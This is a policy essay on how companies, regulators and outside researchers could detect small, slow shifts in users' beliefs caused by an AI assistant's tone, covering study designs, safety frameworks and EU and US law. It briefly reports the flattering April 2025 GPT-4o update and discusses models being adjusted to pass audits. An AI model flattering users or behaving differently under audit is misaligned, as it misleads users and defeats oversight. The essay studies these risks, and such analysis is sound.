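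OpenAI's new checks should make another such episode less likely, but they would be much less effective at catching a slight tilt. The April update's faults were so blatant that they were clear within three days. If an update only made the assistant describe one policy a little more warmly, expert testers would probably notice nothing and users would have nothing to complain about. Tests for flattery also measure the assistant's answers rather than users' beliefs, and neither of OpenAI's accounts reports any measurement of how the update affected those beliefs.

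### Holdouts, staggered releases and linked surveys

To measure slow effects, a company could keep a holdout group, a random sample of users who stay on an old version for a year while everyone else gets the updates. The difference in beliefs between the two groups at the end would reflect all the year's updates combined. Measuring the combined effect matters because updates are frequent. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. If five updates each moved opinion by 0.004 SD in the same direction and the effects didn't fade, the total would be 0.02 SD. Detecting that total would take 39,200 people in each group, compared with 980,000 for a single update.

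The company would have to run and secure an outdated model for a year, and the holdout group would miss improvements. Some of that group would switch to a rival assistant, so researchers would have to survey those who left as well as those who stayed. A holdout also can't detect the influence of habits that the old and new versions share, because that influence cancels out in the comparison, as it did in the eight-week experiment with covert arguments.

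Model versions also differ in more than tone. If a new version explains tax policy better, users may change their minds because they understand more. To isolate the effect of tone, the company could give both groups the same model and vary only its standing instructions about tone.

In a randomised staggered release, everyone gets the new version within a few weeks, but in random order, and the people still waiting serve as the comparison group. Companies that already release updates gradually would only have to slow down and randomise the order. If paying customers or Americans got the new version first, the comparison would partly reflect how they already differed from other users.

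A staggered release can detect only effects that appear before the last users switch. Suppose a new version shifts opinion by 0.02 SD over a year, at a steady pace. After eight weeks, the first users to get it would have moved by only about 0.003 SD, and detecting that would take roughly 40 times as many people as detecting the full year's shift.

Both designs need a measure of belief. The company could survey consenting users before and after the change and link their answers to their usage records. It would know which version each person used, how often they asked about a subject and what the assistant told them. It would need both sources because usage records alone don't measure belief and people's own reports of their use are unreliable.

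Linking survey answers to chat records creates a sensitive file that combines people's political opinions with their private conversations. It also limits the study to people who agree to take part, who may be as unrepresentative as those who donate their chat histories. Random assignment would still make the comparison fair among participants, but the result might not hold for everyone else. Without random assignment, a linked survey has better records than an ordinary panel survey but the same self-selection problem.

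### A six-month study of two versions

The three methods work best together. Suppose a company plans to replace version A of its assistant with version B, and an audit has found that B describes five policies more favourably than A does and five others no differently. The company invites a random sample of users to join a paid study. Participants rate their support for all ten policies from 0 to 100. The company then randomly assigns them either to get B immediately or to stay on A for six months. At the end of the six months, everyone rates the policies again.

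The main outcome is the average rating of the five policies that B describes more favourably. The other five are a check, as in the abstention study proposed earlier. The researchers should also measure salience, confidence and the spread of opinion, any of which could change while average support stayed the same. A few factual questions would help show whether people had become better informed. The researchers need to choose the main outcome in advance so that they can't pick whichever of these results looks best.

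The table shows how many people the study would need at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, assuming that people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, that 2% of invited users join, and that half of those who join finish.

| Smallest detectable effect (SD) | People who finish | People who join | Users invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 450,000 |
| 0.02 | 28,000 | 56,000 | 2.8 million |
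| 0.01 | 113,000 | 226,000 | 11 million |
| 0.005 | 452,000 | 903,000 | 45 million |

On an evenly split yes-or-no question, a shift of 0.01 SD means one user in 200 changes sides, as in the earlier example of a diffuse belief shift. To detect a shift this small, OpenAI would have to invite about 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Paying $20 to everyone who finished would cost about $2.3 million. An academic team would struggle to recruit that many people and could not control which version of ChatGPT they used.

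Most participants would rarely discuss any of the five policies, which would dilute the average effect. The company could use its logs to invite people who often ask about politics. If a fifth of users accounted for the whole shift, an average of 0.02 SD across all users would mean a shift of 0.1 SD in that group, and about 1,100 people completing the study would be enough to detect it. The company should choose these people based on their conversations from before the study, because an assistant's manner can change what people ask about.

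### How spillover would hide the shift

People who stay on version A still talk to friends who use B and read articles written with B. Suppose B directly shifts its users' beliefs by 0.02 SD, and this indirect influence shifts everyone's beliefs, including those of people on A, by another 0.03 SD. The study would measure an effect of 0.02 SD, less than half of the total 0.05 SD shift among B's users.

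Indirect influence can be larger than direct influence. In *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (2012), Robert Bond and colleagues tested a message that encouraged Facebook users to vote in the 2010 US congressional elections. They estimated that it produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and 280,000 more through their social contacts. An assistant's tone may spread much less, because the message was unusually well suited to spreading: it showed users which of their friends had already voted.

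The company could capture more of the spillover by assigning whole towns to A or B. Suppose the 28,000 people who finish live in 200 towns, with 140 in each. People in the same town tend to change their minds together, so each additional person from a town adds less information. If 1% of the variation in opinion that remains after adjusting for earlier answers lies between towns, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 + 139 × 0.01 = 2.39, and the smallest detectable effect rises from 0.02 to about 0.031 SD. Surveying more people in the same 200 towns could not reduce the smallest detectable effect below about 0.024 SD, so a more sensitive study would need more towns.

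The company could also survey people in those towns who don't use the assistant. If their beliefs shifted in the same direction as those of neighbours who use it, that would be direct evidence of spillover. The comparison would still miss influence that spreads between towns through national media or social networks.

### What the companies' safety frameworks cover

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that list the severe risks they prepare for. OpenAI's once included persuasion, but the company removed it on 15 April 2025, ten days before it finished releasing the flattering update. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible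 to remedy. A slow belief shift would not easily qualify because it is hard to measure, not instantaneous, and perhaps reversible.

OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher at RAND Europe, suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators rather than a core risk.

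In May 2026, OpenAI addressed manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk and describes it as strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. It sets graded risk levels for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* appears to be current.

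OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing beforehand. This is partly right for slow influence, because no test before release can cover a year of ordinary use. But the monitoring tools it lists (classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations) are suited to finding suspicious conversations and accounts, and a slight tilt in an assistant's tone might not make any conversation or account look suspicious.

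Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 keeps the threshold and labels it exploratory (Google DeepMind, 2026). A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts over the course of their interactions, leading to severe harm. That wording allows for gradual influence. But Google classes the risk as misuse, meaning harm from people who deliberately exploit a model.

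Google could also miss a change of tone because of its rules for repeating tests. It assesses a new frontier model before the first public release, but it fully assesses a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if this could undermine the earlier case for accepting the model's risks. An update that made the model warmer but no more capable would presumably not get another full assessment.

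Google has also run a study that resembles the first part of the six-month design. According to Google DeepMind (2026), researchers measured participants' attitudes, randomly assigned them to a group without AI or one of two groups with AI, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour again. The steering was explicit in only one of the AI groups. The study used recruited participants, whereas a test of slow influence would have to follow an assistant's users through months of everyday conversations.

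The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no threshold for persuasion. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and the automation of research. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic says it assesses harmful manipulation under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements. The summary there doesn't define the term, so it's unclear whether unintended influence counts.

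OpenAI's and Google's definitions fit a campaign that uses a model to manipulate people, but not an accidental tilt that nobody intended. There is a reasonable case for leaving accidental tilts out of these frameworks, because the frameworks exist to prevent catastrophes and a slow belief shift might be harmless or even beneficial. OpenAI's examples of severe harm include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage.

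The companies' other published standards concern what the assistant does, so a company could meet them all and still not know whether its assistant was changing people's beliefs. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages flattery, and both OpenAI and Anthropic test their models for political bias. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) makes avoiding deceptive actions an aim for Claude, but an assistant can slightly favor one view without deceiving anyone.

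### Consent and the incentive not to look

Many users would object to a company experimenting on their political opinions. Facebook faced a similar objection in 2014, when Adam Kramer and colleagues published *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks*. For a week in 2012, in an experiment involving 689,003 people, Facebook had reduced the number of positive or negative posts that some users saw. Those who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words, and the same was true of negative posts and words. The effects were no larger than about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers had treated agreement to Facebook's terms of use as consent, and after a public outcry the journal published an expression of concern. A company can therefore detect very small effects, at least on what people write, but it may lose users' trust if it experiments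 on them without asking.

The main reply is that AI companies already change what their users read every time they update an assistant, usually without asking them or measuring the effect on their beliefs. If a company considers two versions fit for release, assigning users to them at random exposes nobody to a version it wouldn't have released anyway. This is a good defence of holdouts and staggered releases, but it would not justify giving people a deliberately slanted version or keeping them on one that had turned out to be harmful. For example, if OpenAI had put a holdout group on the April version of GPT-4o, it would have had to end the experiment within days.

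Surveys linked to private conversations should always require explicit consent. Participants who knew which policies the study was about might watch for a slant, which would change the result. The company could instead tell them that they might get different versions and that it would compare their opinions on public issues, then explain the details in a debriefing, as in Google's study. Assigning versions to whole towns raises a harder problem, because people who had never agreed to take part would also get the chosen version.

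Someone could also use the findings to manipulate people. A company that learned which way of answering moved voters by half a point could use it on purpose, or a government could press it to do so. An outside research organisation could protect participants' privacy by holding the individual answers and giving the company only averages, but the company could still tell from the averages which version was more persuasive. Without such a study, however, the company could go on influencing people by accident and have no reason to stop.

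Companies also have little incentive to look for belief shifts. Finding one would invite criticism, lawsuits and regulation, and a company would get little credit for reporting none because many people would doubt its study of itself. A company that never measured its users' beliefs would have no findings to disclose. OpenAI's accounts of the April update are some evidence that a company will discuss its mistakes openly, and the second was frank about the decision to overrule the testers, but the flattery was already public knowledge when OpenAI published them.

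Existing frameworks also put little outside pressure on companies. A review titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concluded that Google's framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. A company that wanted outsiders to believe its results could publish its survey questions and planned analysis before releasing a new version, and commit to reporting the results whatever they were. It would also have to let an outsider check the data, because otherwise no one outside the company could tell whether it had left out inconvenient users or answers.

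## What regulators and outside researchers could detect

Governments can require a company to study a risk it might otherwise ignore, or to share its data with outside researchers. As of December 2026, European Union law does some of both. The United States has no comparable federal rule for the assistants the public uses. Neither appears to require anyone to measure whether an assistant has changed people's beliefs.

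### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI does not have to meet the extra duties until January 2027.

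ChatGPT appears to be the only standalone assistant the Commission has designated under the act. The act should also cover Google's AI summaries and the version of Grok built into X, because they are parts of Google Search and X, which the Commission designated in 2023.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to queries, including by searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users are only part of its EU audience, and that the chat function doesn't always search. They argue that ordinary chat may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has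 to assess. If the Commission disagreed, OpenAI's duties might cover an answer about rent control that draws on web pages, but not one that the model wrote from its training alone.

Article 34 of the act, in the text from the Council of the European Union (2022), requires designated companies to assess "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". The risk can come from the design or functioning of the service, so it need not be intentional. The article sets no minimum effect on each person. On a plain reading, an accidental tilt that changed the mind of one user in 200 could count. Article 35 requires reasonable and proportionate measures against the risk, such as changing the service's design or testing its algorithms more thoroughly.

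This rule comes closer than any other current rule to covering a diffuse shift in belief. But each company carries out its own assessment, and a company that has never measured its users' beliefs can honestly report that it has no evidence of an effect. The rule also covers only negative effects, so someone must decide whether a given shift is negative.

Timing is another weakness. Companies must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. OpenAI considered even the flattering update to GPT-4o fairly subtle, so the company probably would not have classed it as critical.

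A company has to publish its risk assessment within three months of receiving an independent auditor's report, so the public might not see ChatGPT's first one until early 2028. The company can remove confidential information from the published version, but the Commission gets the full text.

*DSA Risk Assessment*, by the European civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, reviews how large platforms have assessed risks to civic discourse. One of its criteria is whether a company treats a risk as structural, meaning that its own service can cause it, or as misuse by others. The distinction matters here because a company that looks only for misuse will miss an unintended slant in its assistant's tone.

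### Data that researchers can demand

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* describes the two ways Article 40 lets researchers get data from a designated company. One covers data already publicly accessible on the service, and is also open to researchers at nonprofit groups. It is much more useful for studying posts on X than for studying an assistant's answers, because those are mostly private.

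Vetted researchers can also request data that the public can't see. They have to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, publish their results free of charge and show that they can protect the data. Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, would decide on requests for ChatGPT's data because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of data that vetted researchers can request, including records of the content each user saw, the results of A/B tests and logs of changes to moderation systems. A company can object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Commercial interests alone don't justify an automatic refusal, but the regulator may require researchers to work inside a secure system.

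Researchers studying tone would ideally request data on which users were randomly assigned a new version, when they got it, what responses they received and how their beliefs changed. The first three kinds of data probably exist for some updates, but the data on beliefs probably doesn't. Article 40 gives researchers access to existing data but does not let them order an experiment. If OpenAI has never kept a holdout group or surveyed its users about public issues, it has no results to hand over.

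Researchers could try to add the missing survey. Suppose OpenAI tested a warmer version on 1% of its EU search users, or about 1.6 million people, and kept an equally large comparison group. If 1% of each group answered a survey, the researchers would have about 15,900 people per group and could usually detect a difference of 0.03 SD. But they would have to run the survey while the two groups still had different versions, and they might not hear about the test until it was over. If OpenAI objected to the request, the objection stage alone could take a month.

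*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) concludes that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hinder this kind of research. But the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. That study concerns clicks, which companies routinely record, unlike beliefs.

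The Commission and the Irish regulator can demand any data they need to check compliance, and can ask a company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. They could therefore ask OpenAI whether it has ever measured the effect of an update on beliefs. Even a "no" would be useful, because it would show that a risk assessment that found no problem lacked evidence for that conclusion.

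### Why the ban on manipulation doesn't reach a slight tilt

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's 2024 AI Act prohibits AI systems from using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour. The prohibition applies only if the distortion appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

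A lack of intent would not necessarily protect a company. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains that the ban can apply to a system that learned manipulative techniques because training on human feedback rewarded them. That resembles what went wrong with the flattering version of GPT-4o. The guidelines exempt incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions.

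Accurate information is not necessarily exempt. The guidelines draw on EU consumer law, under which accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision, so tone could in principle be part of a banned technique.

A slight tilt falls outside the ban because its effect on each person is too small. The Commission interprets "material distortion" as a substantial impact rather than a minor influence. It takes significant harm to mean serious damage to people's health or their financial and economic interests, possibly combined with wider harm to society. The number of people affected counts when judging whether harm is significant, but the effect on each person must still be material. Someone who becomes slightly more favourable to nuclear power because of an assistant's wording has suffered no such harm, even if six million people shift in the same way.

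The guidelines are not binding, and a court could be less strict. But the act itself requires significant harm, and the Commission favours a narrow interpretation because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. This seems sensible for an outright ban, which could cover ordinary persuasion if the threshold were much lower. The ban would more plausibly apply to a version that urged impulsive actions, as the April 2025 update did, if someone were seriously harmed.

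### "Harmful manipulation" in the code of practice

The AI Act also requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. The definition emphasises influence that builds up over several turns of a conversation and that people can't reasonably detect. Both features fit a slow belief shift, but "strategic" and "targeting" imply that someone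 is pursuing a goal, which isn't the case when an assistant's tilt is accidental.

Signatories also have to consider other possible risks, including risks to democratic processes. But a company could argue that an assistant's influence on opinion doesn't count, because the act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. In the 2023 writing experiment described earlier, GPT-3 shifted opinions through its suggestions, so this kind of influence doesn't require an advanced model. An assistant's large audience is still a good reason to worry about it, but under the code, wide reach alone doesn't make a risk systemic.

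Companies and officials are still working out what to test. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories has discussed how to define realistic manipulation scenarios, including some involving chatbots. A scenario in which an ordinary user asks everyday questions for a year would make the code much more relevant to the effects of tone.

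For now, the code may be most useful as a source of information. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report that describes the versions in use, the principles the model should follow and its standing instructions. With those instructions and access to the model, the AI Office could repeat the test that researchers ran on Grok's explanations of abortion posts, removing one guideline at a time to see which caused the tilt.

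The code also requires monitoring after release but leaves the choice of methods largely to the company. Its examples include collecting user feedback, watching public forums and supporting independent research on a model's effects, which could include its effects on beliefs. A company that relied only on user feedback might learn little, as OpenAI did from its users' ratings in April 2025.

### What public bodies have tried

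The UK AI Security Institute has come closest to studying assistants' effects on political beliefs. It published the survey of voters' use of chatbots around the 2024 election, and its researchers took part in the trial that compared chatbots with web search. But the trial measured people before and after a short task, and no public body appears to have followed assistant users' beliefs for years. The institute cannot order a company to change an assistant, which may make it easier for companies to cooperate.

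Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the Netherlands' data protection authority audited the answers of four chatbots. It gave them the views of fictional voters and asked which party suited each one. More than 56% of the time, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom or the left-wing alliance GreenLeft–Labour. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. An audit can easily detect a pattern that strong. But the test covered direct requests for voting advice, which are rare in Anthropic's usage data.

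A company may also recognise regulators' tests and adjust its model to pass them. Augustin Godinot and colleagues, some of them at PEReN, a French government unit that helps regulators examine digital services, studied this problem in *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (2024). They proved that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing the audit questions can beat random sampling. This result concerned statistical measures such as equal treatment of different groups, but the same caution applies to tone. It adds to the case for keeping some audit questions secret and drawing them at random from a large pool.

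An audit by a public body would still not measure people's beliefs. Merlin Stein, Jamie Bernardi and Connor Dunlop argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) that governments should combine information on which products use AI models, how people use those products, and what harms or benefits follow. If a statistics office surveyed people about public issues every quarter and also recorded which assistant and version each of them used, it could check whether users' opinions moved after an update. It could not do this with unlinked records of model updates and public opinion.

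Governments monitor medicines after approval because trials may miss rare side effects. Shifts in belief are harder to monitor because people can't report a small change in their own opinion that they never noticed, whereas a doctor can report a patient's unusual reaction to a drug. Many proposals for AI monitoring rely on incident reports, which would miss these shifts, so detecting them would require regular surveys.

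### What outsiders can do without a company's help

Researchers don't have to wait for any of these laws. The table shows what they could do with public access and what more they could do with data that only companies hold.

| Data | Who can get it | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to a set of questions | Anyone with access to the assistant | Detecting a two-point tilt with about 4,900 answers |
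| Repeated surveys joined to donated chats | Any team that can recruit and pay participants | Following individuals' exposure and beliefs over time |
| A model with altered standing instructions | Anyone who buys developer access | Randomised experiments on tone |
| Exact dates on which each user changed version | The company, and possibly vetted researchers | Sharper comparisons before and after an update |
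| Results from holdout groups | The company, if it has created any | Estimating the combined effect of a year's updates |

A standing panel would be the most valuable addition. Suppose a university recruited enough people for 9,800 to complete every survey, half of them users of ChatGPT and half users of other assistants. With an earlier measurement of each opinion, the university could usually detect a difference of 0.034 SD, the size of the covert effect in the eight-week experiment. Paying each person $10 per survey for four surveys a year would cost about $390,000 a year. After every update, the university would run an audit and compare opinions on the policies whose descriptions had changed with opinions on the rest. The comparison would be weaker than a randomised release because users would have chosen their own assistants.

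Exact version dates would make the panel more sensitive. If 30% of the interviews classed as "before the update" came from people who already had the new version, the estimated change would shrink to 70% of its true size, and researchers would need about twice as many people to detect it. A company could prevent this error without exposing anyone's conversations by publishing when each update began, when it finished and what share of users had it on each day.

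Public audits also need protection. Companies' terms of use may restrict automated testing, and a company can close an auditor's account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues urged AI companies to promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test their systems in good faith. The EU code contains a similar promise for the independent evaluators that a signatory selects, and it normally prevents the company from delaying publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Researchers whom no company has selected have weaker protection.

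### From monitoring tone to prescribing it

A government that measures the tone of AI assistants may be tempted to dictate it. If officials could show that an assistant described their policies unfavourably, they could call it biased and use the evidence to press its maker to change it. China already requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". People who fear political control of information may well see a slight, accidental bias as less dangerous than a public authority with the power to correct it.

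The United States has a milder policy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, states that the language models federal agencies buy should be truthful and ideologically neutral. It also states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market, so it doesn't directly govern the assistants that the public uses.

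However, the order's idea of neutrality is one-sided. Its examples of bias include a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people and one that would not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. It also cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma, and gives no equivalent from the right. A president with different politics could keep the word "neutral" and replace the examples.

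The guidance that followed, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), is more even-handed. It restates the principle of neutrality without the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. It requires agencies to obtain from sellers basic documents and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for a model's standing instructions and the results of bias tests, such as those using pairs of political prompts. The guidance sets no passing score, but a seller that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. It will lapse in December 2027 unless the office extends it. In May 2026, the US Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) passed these requirements on within that department.

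The US rules would do little to detect a slow belief shift. They prohibit developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements, so they don't cover an accidental tilt, and they concern answers rather than beliefs. They could still influence what the public reads, because a company may not want to maintain one model for the government and another for everyone else. It is hard to tell whether this has happened. If a company's answers moved to the right after the July 2025 order, the order could have caused it, but so could new training data or user complaints.

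Companies may also face conflicting demands. Agencies can ask US sellers to disclose any changes made to comply with another government's regulations. If OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's tone to reduce a risk it had identified under the Digital Services Act, the company might have to report the change to a US agency that considered it bias.

Courts may limit how far US federal and state governments can regulate the tone of AI assistants. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". Courts have not settled how far that protection extends to text that an AI model writes.

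The risk that a government would use measurement to control what assistants say is a good reason to separate measurement from enforcement. An independent statistics office or a group of universities could publish how each assistant's answers and its users' opinions had changed, without having the power to order new wording. It could also publish its questions after retiring them, so that critics could check them for slant. Politics could still interfere, since someone has to choose the topics and a government could cut the funding. But without any public measurement, only the companies would know about a slant in their assistants' answers, and a government could still pressure them in private.

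### Who sets the neutral baseline

Anyone who reports a tilt has to state the baseline they measured it against. Two standards auditors use, equal treatment of both sides and users' own ratings, work poorly on questions of fact, as described earlier. Experts can judge the evidence, but many people distrust them. The midpoint between a country's political parties moves when the parties do, and it differs between countries that use the same assistant.

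Regulators can track how an assistant's tone changes between versions without deciding which version is neutral. But this can't reveal a bias that was there from the start. It also doesn't distinguish corrections from new errors, so someone still has to judge whether a change was an improvement.

Ben Tappin, who studies political persuasion, argues that whether an assistant's influence is harmful depends on what people would otherwise have read. In a hypothetical example, an assistant describes a policy favourably 52% of the time, and each of its users previously relied on one of three newspapers.

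| Previous source | Share of users | Favourable coverage in that source | Change after switching to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive newspaper | 40% | 60% | −8 points |
| Balanced newspaper | 40% | 50% | +2 points |
| Critical newspaper | 20% | 45% | +7 points |

On average, users now see favourable coverage 1 percentage point less often than before, even though the assistant leans slightly in favour of the policy. An audit against a 50% benchmark would correctly report a favourable tilt, but a regulator who assumed that this tilt was raising support for the policy could get the direction of the effect wrong. The UK trial's comparison of chatbots with web search was valuable for this reason.

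Tappin's point also has limits. Many people who ask an assistant about a tariff would otherwise have read nothing about it, so for them the whole effect is new. Assistants could also draw readers away from newspapers until some papers close, and a comparison with the remaining sources would then miss what was lost. Readers of the three newspapers could discover their papers' different errors by arguing with one another, but people who all use the same assistant share its errors and may have no one nearby who has read anything else.
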